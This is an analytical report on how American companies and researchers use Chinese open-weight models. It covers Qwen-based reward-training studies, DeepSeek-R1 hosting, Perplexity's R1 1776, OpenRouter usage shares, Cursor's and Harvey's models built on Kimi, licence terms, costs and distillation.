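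The delay in publishing patent applications and Qwen's late rise probably account for most of the gap. A fair test would count references to Qwen and to Gemma, an American open model of similar age, in applications filed in the same months of 2025. Enough of those applications will be public by mid-2027. If Gemma appears often and Qwen hardly ever, caution about Qwen will be a much stronger explanation.

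### When a result depends on Qwen

American university researchers have benefited greatly from Qwen, which comes in sizes they can afford to train further. But if most laboratories test their ideas on the same model, they may mistake a quirk of that model for something true of models in general.

The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Berkeley. The team studied a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program rewards those that match the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. When the team rewarded answers at random instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

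The same random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's own model. A laboratory that tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited the method with a large gain that almost any reward would have produced. Shao and colleagues advised researchers to check such methods on several model families rather than rely on a single default. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, also co-wrote the report on Qwen's lead in downloads.

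Shao and colleagues traced the gain to a detail of the training algorithm, which limits how much one update can raise a word's probability to a percentage of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a word at 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random updates, they argued, this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing computer code that it did not run in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in over 90% afterward.

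In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 test. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size, and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in a test published after its release. When the team trained Qwen on new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards did not.

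They also found that much of the apparent gain came from making up for a low starting score. The Qwen base model scored well below its real ability when the researchers put each question in the usual chat format, and training partly taught it to handle that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related objection, finding that the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, did not match those in official releases or standardised tests. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen's internal workings for the cause and reported that spurious training activates a route to stored answers.

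Memorisation does not fully explain the gains from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama also gained from them, but only on two of the tasks tested. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and argued that the limit on updates was not the cause. They suggested that a random reward reinforces few wrong answers when a model already answers most questions correctly. One co-author works for Alibaba's American research arm, which has an interest in the finding that such gains are not a sign that Qwen was contaminated. The Llama result is more useful because contamination of Qwen cannot explain it.

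The most informative later experiments used OLMo 2, because the Allen Institute publishes copies of the model saved at many points in its training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these copies after training them on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of general training on web text, and the other from shortly after the start of a later stage with more specialised material. On newly generated problems, the later copy's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier copy never passed 9.5%. A still later copy reached up to 68.5% after training on meaningless strings accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but its score barely changed when the instruction was left out.

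The best runs make the method look better than it is. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs with those same answers, and a researcher needs the correct answers, which the training did without, to pick out the best run. But Mao and colleagues showed that random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability in a model that has not memorised the problems. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in this kind of training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the cause as an open question.

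Nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the OLMo experiment on Qwen, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data or a similar series of intermediate copies. Wu and colleagues had to infer from Qwen's answers that it had seen the test. Alibaba's engineers can use Fudan's free audit of Qwen and the published experiments in training it, many of them by American academics, when they build the next version. The methods that other laboratories tune on Qwen are also likely to suit Qwen best.

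## DeepSeek-R1 and hosted use: how Chinese models reached American servers

Most universities and companies can't run the largest open-weight models on their own machines, so they pay an inference host to run them. American hosts already offered some Chinese models in 2024, but DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first that many Americans wanted.

### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek said in its release note that R1 performed as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. It published the weights under the MIT licence, so anyone could change R1, sell access to it or train other models on its outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI soon alleged that DeepSeek had done this.

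DeepSeek also published its training method, which combines two rounds of fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning. Its engineers first fine-tuned their V3 base model on a few thousand worked examples. The model then attempted mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. The engineers then fine-tuned V3 again on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems that the model from the previous stage had solved. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

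The method decides how strongly to reinforce an answer by comparing it with the rest of a group of answers to the same problem. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Many earlier systems needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was. Comparing the answers with each other avoids training one.

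DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or most of its training code. Within days of the model's release, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts in public.

### Llama's round trip

DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1, which it made by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek argued that a small model learns more from a large model's reasoning than from its own reinforcement learning. In its main test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on these examples solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead.

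DeepSeek built the Llama versions from American weights, and they then became available to American users. The larger one began as Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. DeepSeek rated it about equal to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. By the end of January, Groq and Cerebras, two Californian makers of AI chips, were offering fast access to it on their own hardware. Lambert and Brand counted 4.6 million downloads of it by May 2026, compared with 24.7 million for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version, which runs on cheaper machines.

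Meta received no money from this, but its engineers could study what DeepSeek had done to their model, and Llama's users gained a reasoning model, which Meta had not yet offered them. DeepSeek demonstrated its method on the best-known American open model, though it could have used the four Qwen models alone.

Meta's conditions still applied to the Llama versions. According to Modular, an American company that makes software for running models, the distilled models carry either Apache 2.0 or Llama terms, depending on the base model. Llama's licence requires the name of a model built on Llama to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called its model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

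### Who sees the prompts and who gets paid

R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used 8 bits per parameter, so the weights take up about 671 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has slightly too little memory, at 640 gigabytes, but one with eight of the newer H200s has 1,128. Few ordinary companies owned such a server in January 2025, but the hosts did, and the MIT licence let them offer R1 without an agreement with DeepSeek.

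OpenRouter listed R1 on the day of its release. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025) lists the model's early price as $0.75 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud on 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Questions typed into the app go to DeepSeek, which stores user data in China, according to its privacy policy. When someone else runs the model's weights, questions go to whoever operates the machine, not to DeepSeek.

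| How an American company uses R1 | Who receives its prompts | Whom it pays |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or paid service | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, though the app is free |
| An American host | The host | The host |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter and the host that handles the request | OpenRouter, which pays the host |
| The company's own servers | Nobody else | Its suppliers of chips and electricity |

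Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many American start-ups use hosts for this reason. Airbnb told CNBC that its limited use of Chinese models was "routed exclusively through U.S.-based, certified providers", as quoted in Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. A request sent through OpenRouter can still go to a Chinese host unless the customer rules that out.

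Running DeepSeek's models on another company's servers protects the customer's data, but it also means that DeepSeek isn't paid. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on model access than on salaries before it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. It reported that its costs fell by about 95%, according to *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. DeepSeek earns money from such a switch only if the customer buys from DeepSeek itself. Otherwise, the host keeps the revenue and DeepSeek gains some reputation.

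### Perplexity's R1 1776

Running R1 on servers in Virginia keeps users' questions from going to China, but the model still gives the same answers because DeepSeek trained its behaviour into the weights. R1 often refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, or repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

Perplexity, an American AI search company that was already running R1 on Western servers, tried to remove the model's censorship by further training. On 18 February 2025 it released the weights of R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. According to the company, human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to find user queries on these topics, and collected about 40,000 of them in several languages. It was harder to obtain factual answers with convincing reasoning for the model to imitate.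 Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on these answers.

One of Perplexity's examples was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 avoided the question and recited Beijing's position, whereas R1 1776 discussed Nvidia's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories. Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reported that the model answered them freely, with almost no loss of mathematical or reasoning ability.

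Perplexity ran these tests itself, on the kind of question it had trained the model to answer. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can remove outright refusals, but much weaker evidence that it removes slant on topics nobody had listed, such as how the model describes a Chinese company. Perplexity also had to decide what counted as a factual answer, so its users were relying on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's.

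The MIT licence permits all of this without DeepSeek's approval. Perplexity did the same with the Llama version, so Meta, DeepSeek and Perplexity had each trained those weights in turn.

### Token shares on OpenRouter

R1 and its predecessor V3 soon accounted for most hosted use of open models on OpenRouter. In June 2025 the two had 75.6% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's data. The combined share of Chinese models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

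DeepSeek lost its early dominance, falling to 31.1% by January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model only weeks old. Xiaomi had offered that model for free at first, which probably helped. A host's customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so a maker's share of hosted use can fall much faster than its share of derivatives.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand only the ten most-used open models for each month, so Meta's recorded share of zero means that no Llama model reached the top ten. For example, if the tenth model had processed 10 billion tokens in August and five Llama models had processed 9 billion each, Meta's recorded share would still have been zero, despite its total of 45 billion. The fall from 37.4% shows that Llama lost its leading place, but people may still have been using it.

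Longpre and colleagues found that OpenRouter tilts towards models not sold elsewhere, which probably inflates Chinese models' share relative to closed American ones. A company that wants GPT can go straight to OpenAI, while one that wants a new Chinese model but not a Chinese supplier has more reason to use OpenRouter. The tilt matters less when comparing Qwen with Llama, because many hosts sell both.

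Later figures cover open and closed models together. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as a year earlier. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models processed 111.16 trillion tokens and American models 19.21 trillion, and Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row.

Those two totals leave nearly 80 trillion tokens unaccounted for, apparently because they cover only the nine most-used models. Chinese models still led that week, but their share could have been anywhere from 53%, if all the missing tokens went to American models, to 91%, if they all went to Chinese ones.

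Week-to-week changes are even less reliable. The Chinese total fell by about 8 trillion tokens that week, although the three leading Chinese models together gained 9 trillion. Other Chinese models had probably dropped out of the top nine.

Token counts also reflect automated work more than people's choices. AI agents produce 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). One agent checking code all night can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions, and its owner has a strong reason to run it on the cheapest adequate model. DeepSeek's two V4.1-Flash models alone processed 80 trillion tokens in the November week.

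### Where the 46% came from

Chinese models' weekly share of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter peaked at 46%, according to a CNBC report excerpted by Human Progress and summarised by Quartz (2026). The share had been above 30% every week since 8 February, after averaging 11% over the previous twelve months. In July 2026, a claim spread that Chinese models had 46% of all American companies' AI traffic, but CNBC's figure covered only purchases through OpenRouter.

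The figure soon changed, reaching 63% in the first week of July before settling at about 58% by the middle of the month, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. These percentages still describe only one platform.

Few American companies use such platforms. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, examined its customers' spending in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for a platform of this kind, up from 4.5% in January. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses buying AI. Of these companies, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding cheaper models rather than leaving the American ones. Ramp's measure would miss a company that runs R1 on its own servers or uses it through Azure, where the charge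 looks like any other cloud bill.

Menlo Ventures' September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies gives a broader estimate. Open models from all countries accounted for 19% of the companies' token use, up from 11% a year earlier, so Chinese open models accounted for at most 19%. That is about a third of the share that OpenRouter's data suggested for July. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in the success of closed models and of the platform that sells their cheaper rivals.

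Open models handled 19% of tokens but made up only 4% of spending, down from 6%, because they cost less than closed models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) reports average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a company with the average mix would spend about $2.50 on 19 million open-model tokens and $57 on 81 million closed-model tokens, so open models would make up 4% of its spending.

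Chinese models took 89% of that small open-model budget. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Qwen 3%, while Llama had 7%. Qwen's share was low even though it leads in downloads and derivatives, which come mostly from small models that people run themselves.

A customer who rents Kimi from an American host pays that host, although 岳's headline says this money goes to Chinese companies. 凤凰网 is more accurate in saying that the models' makers are not the ones profiting. Moonshot may earn more from hosts with Kimi K3 than DeepSeek did with R1, because K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

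### How far behind the closed models

In January 2025 DeepSeek compared R1 with a model that OpenAI had fully released only the month before. Since then, the best Chinese open models have stayed fairly near the closed American ones without catching up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told CNBC in July 2026 that they were six to nine months behind.

The gap between Chinese models and American closed models depends on the task. Quartz reports that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a prominent test of agents, at about a fifth of the price. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes another comparison that summer in which the two best performers were Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99 to run, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. But Fortune (2026) judged that the American closed models still led on the hardest reasoning.

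Some of the advertised price differences exaggerate the saving. Sinolytics calculates that Claude Opus 4.8 costs 89 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but this compares Anthropic's large model with one that DeepSeek built to be cheap. The fourfold difference between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is more informative because both models did the same job well.

American open models were further behind. Lambert and Brand report that by January 2026 the best Chinese open model had reached 68.4 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of the best American one. The index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines many benchmarks into one score. The firm has since revised it, so that score can't be compared with those of models from late 2026.

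American companies' spending also suggests that the remaining gap matters to them. In September 2026 they used closed models for 81% of their tokens, even though these cost over five times as much per token. Existing contracts and worries about Chinese suppliers must explain part of this. But neither would stop a company from moving its work to gpt-oss or Llama on an American server, and few had done so.

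## American products built on Chinese weights: Harvey, Cursor and others

Some American companies train Chinese models further and sell the result under their own names, so their customers may not know whose weights they are using. The coding company Cursor and the legal software company Harvey have both published detailed accounts of how they did this with models from Moonshot AI.

### Cursor's Composer 2

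Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change programs. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, its own coding model, without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and read the name of the model Cursor was requesting. The name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning.

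Cursor confirmed this within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to name the base model. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American host, under an authorised commercial partnership.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the model. Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how efficiently they ran. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued the model's general training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in close copies of the environment its customers use. It had first tested part of this method on a small Qwen model, which was cheaper than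 experimenting on Kimi.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, drawn from its engineers' coding sessions, while the previous Composer scored 44.2. That comparison doesn't separate what Cursor's training added from what a better base model added. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. On that estimate, training its own base instead of using Moonshot's would have increased Cursor's computation by about a third. It would also have required trillions of tokens of general text and many months with nothing to sell. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that Cursor started from an open model to get something useful to customers quickly, and then specialised it.

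Cursor had few American models to choose from. VentureBeat considers Llama 4 too weak and Google's Gemma 3, at 27 billion parameters, too small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, a sixth as many as Kimi K2.5. The investor Tomasz Tunguz points out that it was also about eight months old, while Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super only days before Composer 2 came out, too late for Cursor to use it.

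### Harvey Tenet

Harvey sells software for reviewing and drafting legal documents. It had relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI is one of its investors, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. On 20 August 2026, Harvey introduced a research preview of its own model, Harvey Tenet, which it and Fireworks had trained from Kimi K3.

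Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 practice tasks. Each has a short request from an imaginary law partner and a folder of client documents, with the legal problems spread over several files. The model searches the folder and writes a finished document, such as a memo. A second model grades the document against a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 50 per task on average. The reward rises with the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. After comparing several graders, Harvey chose Kimi K2.6, so a Moonshot model also graded the work. The material came from public legal sources, human experts and synthetic data, and Harvey says it used no customer data.

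Harvey adapted K3 using low-rank adaptation, which learns a comparatively small correction to Moonshot's weights instead of retraining the whole model. Chinese researchers had used the same method in 2023 to adapt Llama to Chinese. Harvey's training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. Harvey has not published the cost, but at an assumed rent of $6 per chip-hour, 150 chips running for 1,460 hours would cost about $1.3 million, excluding staff and the experts' fees. That is less than two days of Harvey's revenue, which The Next Web puts at more than $350 million a year.

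The two months are hard to reconcile with the dates, because Moonshot published K3's weights only 24 days before Harvey announced Tenet. Harvey may have had early access, or the two months may include trial runs on older models. If Harvey used the chips on K3 for only those 24 days, renting them would have cost about $0.5 million.

On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. According to Fireworks AI, Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks that Harvey had held back from training, and the original K3 passed 10.8%. A small improvement on each criterion can have this effect. Suppose every task has 50 criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability p. It then passes a task with probability p⁵⁰:

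0.9565⁵⁰ ≈ 0.108 and 0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.197

Raising p from about 95.7% to 96.8% would therefore nearly double the pass rate. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows why saying that one model passes "almost twice as many" tasks can overstate how different the two models' documents look to a lawyer.

Tenet cost $5.92 per task to run, compared with $5.62 for K3. Dividing by the pass rates gives about $30 per fully passed task for Tenet and $52 for K3. Four in five of Tenet's documents still failed at least one criterion, so a lawyer would have to check all of them.

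Some of the other results are weaker than they look. On contract work, Tenet scored 11.3% and K3 9.3%, but the test has only 50 tasks, so the difference is one task. Fireworks also cites a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on a corporate law test from another company, Mercor, as evidence that Tenet's training carried over to unfamiliar work. But according to Harvey's appendix, the original K3 scored 67.5% on the same test when run in Harvey's own software, so more than half of the rise came from the software around the model.

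Differences in testing also affect scores on LAB. Moonshot AI advertises a score of 26.7% for unmodified K3 on a version of LAB run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is higher than Tenet's score on Harvey's version. Tenet is probably better than K3 at Harvey's kind of task because it was trained on such tasks, but how much better is uncertain.

Harvey also trained models from two other Chinese makers. It adapted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to examine companies before a takeover and to extract facts from thousands of documents. For extraction, Harvey reports that the model gave slightly better answers and much better citations than the strongest competing models, at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey also adapted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to search a law firm's past cases.

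Harvey called Tenet a preview and was still working to bring its research into production. The Next Web was therefore premature in writing that Harvey had put Chinese weights "underneath privileged client work".

Harvey changed its base model far less than Cursor did. European Commission guidelines offer a rough way to compare the two. They treat a company that significantly modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version, with the legal duties that follow, and set the threshold at about a third of the original model's training computation. Cursor says it used about three times the original amount. The Next Web judges that Harvey almost certainly stayed well below a third.

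### Companies that use the models as they are

Other companies have disclosed much less. DoorDash, the food delivery company, gives what Fortune (2026) calls "lower-level work" to a Kimi model. Airbnb has said it makes limited use of Chinese models. It isn't clear from either account how much of the company's work the models do, and neither company has described retraining one.

Disclosures like these can't show how common the practice is. Cursor confirmed its base model only after an outsider identified it. Surveys have a similar weakness because they depend on managers knowing which models their companies use. A manager whose engineers use Composer may well count it as an American model.

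### What Kimi's licence asks of large users

Moonshot has tightened its licence terms. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the permissive MIT licence, requiring large products to display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for K3 kept that rule and also requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

The Next Web mentions the agreement in connection with Harvey, whose revenue is far above the $20 million threshold. But only businesses that offer "Model as a Service" need the agreement. Moonshot AI defines this as giving outsiders a model to run or fine-tune, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products in which the model works only within particular features, which probably includes a legal assistant. Harvey also wants to help law firms build their own specialised models.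 That might not be excluded if Harvey lets the firms fine-tune K3, because this would come close to Moonshot's definition. If it isn't excluded, Harvey would need an agreement before using K3 commercially at all.

The naming rule could apply to Harvey sooner, because Harvey earns about $29 million a month and the threshold is $20 million. Cursor was well above the same threshold in the K2 licence. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's revenue near $2.6 billion a year, or over $200 million a month. VentureBeat suspected that Cursor had not initially met the naming requirement, but Moonshot did not complain publicly and may have settled the matter in its agreement with Fireworks.

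K3's licence drops both conditions for anyone who uses the model through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners". A large American company that uses such a host therefore doesn't have to display the name or negotiate with Moonshot. This lets Moonshot earn money from companies that would not sign a contract with it directly.

A host can also add its own restrictions. Databricks, an American data company, describes the Kimi models it offers as proprietary and forbids customers from using them, or their outputs, to build anything that competes with the models. Moonshot's K3 licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model and sell the result, so a Databricks customer has fewer rights than someone who downloads the same files from Hugging Face.

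### Who is paid for a month of Kimi K3

In late July 2026, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same, according to Willison (2026). At those prices, an American software company that puts 10 billion tokens into K3 each month and gets 1 billion back would pay $30,000 for input and $15,000 for output, or $45,000 a month in total.

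If the company buys from Moonshot, Moonshot receives the whole $45,000 and has to pay for the computing. If it buys from an American host, the split depends on the host's contract. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. At 30%, Moonshot would receive $13,500 and the host would keep $31,500.

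The company could also run K3 itself. The weights would fit on a server with eight B300 chips and about 2.3 terabytes of memory. At $6 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $35,000 for a 730-hour month. It would have to process an average of 3,800 input tokens and 380 output tokens per second. If the company needed a second server for busy hours or breakdowns, the monthly cost would rise to about $70,000.

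| Who runs K3 | The company pays | Moonshot receives | American firms receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $45,000 | $45,000 | Nothing directly |
| An American host that owes 30% | $45,000 | $13,500 | $31,500 |
| The company, on one rented server | About $35,000 | Nothing | About $35,000 |
| The company, on two rented servers | About $70,000 | Nothing | About $70,000 |

These amounts are revenue, and the host's profit depends on how fully it uses its servers. If the host had to rent a whole server for this one customer at $35,000 a month, it would lose $3,500 a month. If the same server could handle three such customers, the host would take in $135,000, pay Moonshot $40,500 and have $59,500 left after rent.

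The 30% was an opening position, and nobody had announced a deal by late August. The parties still had to agree on the split, access to data and how Moonshot could verify the token counts that cloud companies reported. Reuters' sources said some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements. These agreements may be one reason most hosts charged the same price, since hosts that owed Moonshot nothing could more easily have undercut each other.

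K3 was not always the cheapest choice. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* lists Grok 4.5, a new American model, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those prices, the company in the example would pay $26,000 for the same number of tokens, less than for K3 by any route. Price alone therefore doesn't explain why an American company would build on K3; Harvey, for example, needed weights that it could train.

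### Cursor's partial move away from Kimi

Cursor is the clearest example of an American company starting to move away from a Chinese base model, though it still uses one. Its Composer 2.5 model is again built on Kimi K2.5, but 85% of the computation went into Cursor's additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and exercised it in June.

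The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was by then training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten to twenty times the computation of its earlier models. This was evidently Grok 4.5, which the two companies released in July.

Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.5 doesn't mention Moonshot or China. The timing suggests that Cursor trained its own base model because it finally had enough chips. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said that Cursor might soon stop relying on Moonshot. But Cursor kept selling Composer 2.5 and promised more models of that size, without saying what they would be built on.

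If Cursor wanted to use K3 as a base, it would face stricter terms than before. The licence counts the business and revenue of a company's affiliates, and Cursor's affiliate SpaceX sells access to Grok. Cursor would therefore need an agreement with Moonshot unless it used a certified host.

### Free research or a new dependence

American companies can gain a great deal from these models while paying their makers little. Moonshot paid to develop Kimi K2.5 and earned from Cursor's success only whatever Fireworks paid it. Kimi doesn't account for all of Cursor's revenue, because Cursor also sells an editor and access to other companies' models. But Cursor got a competitive model of its own within weeks of K2.5's release, and it kept the data, training tasks and experience when it moved on to Grok 4.5. Tunguz, who invests in start-ups, argues that open models help small American companies compete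 with large ones. Without open models, Harvey would have had to keep renting models from companies that could become its competitors.

American AI laboratories may lose revenue when companies build products on Chinese weights. Harvey no longer pays OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the legal tasks it moves to Tenet. Menlo Ventures' survey figures give a rough upper limit on the loss across the whole market. Closed laboratories would have earned about 23% more if companies had bought all their open-model tokens from them at average prices. The real loss must be much smaller, because few customers would buy as many tokens at more than five times the price, and some of the open models were American.

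Moonshot can also change its terms with every release, as it did between K2 and K3. Harvey can keep its K3 files, but its low-rank correction works only with K3. To use a newer or an American base model, Harvey would have to train a new correction, though it could reuse the practice tasks.

American policy adds another risk. US officials accuse Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build K3, which Moonshot denies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) also raises the concern that American cloud companies would give Moonshot worldwide distribution and income. If the US government banned such an arrangement, a company using K3 through one of those clouds could suddenly lose its supplier.

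*Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin, who called Harvey's model a great example of what companies can do with open-weight models. He regretted that America was "lagging behind" in developing them.

So far the companies seem to have gained more than they have risked. Cursor released its own model four months after it launched Composer 2, and Harvey has trained models from three Chinese makers, so neither depends on Moonshot alone. But Cursor needed SpaceX's computers to train its own base model, and Harvey would still have a Chinese supplier if it moved from Moonshot to Zhipu or Alibaba. A smaller company would need a good American open model to become independent of China.

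Harvey's bills from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before and after it deployed Tenet would show how much revenue the American laboratories lost. Moonshot's contracts with its hosts would show how much of the customers' money reaches China. Harvey could best test its dependence on Moonshot by training an American open model on the same 1,750 tasks and publishing the cost and the score. If that model scored close to Tenet, Harvey could replace Moonshot's model for roughly the price of another training run.

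## Training on another model's outputs: American influence on Chinese models, and the reverse

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a Chinese laboratory learn from an American model whose weights it can't download. If the laboratory then publishes its own model's weights, American companies can download a model trained partly on an American model's outputs, but public counts will record only the download from China.

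Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training its models on answers from Claude. If those answers went into K2.5, Cursor got part of Claude's ability from a Chinese company. Someone counting derivatives would still credit everything to Moonshot, and someone comparing weights would not find an American parent.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the method that Google researchers published in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. At each position in the text, it minimises:

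−Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives "rises" 70% and "increases" 25%, the student learns that both words fit. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word the model outputs, say "rises", and can only train the student to minimise −log p_S("rises"), as with any other text. For this reason, Lambert argues in Interconnects that what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data.

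The teacher model's reasoning is usually more useful for training than its final answer, because it contains the steps. Lambert thinks this is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. A teacher model can also generate practice problems or grade the student model's attempts at them.

AI companies routinely distill their own models. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, for example. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

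### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of disguising its methods, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

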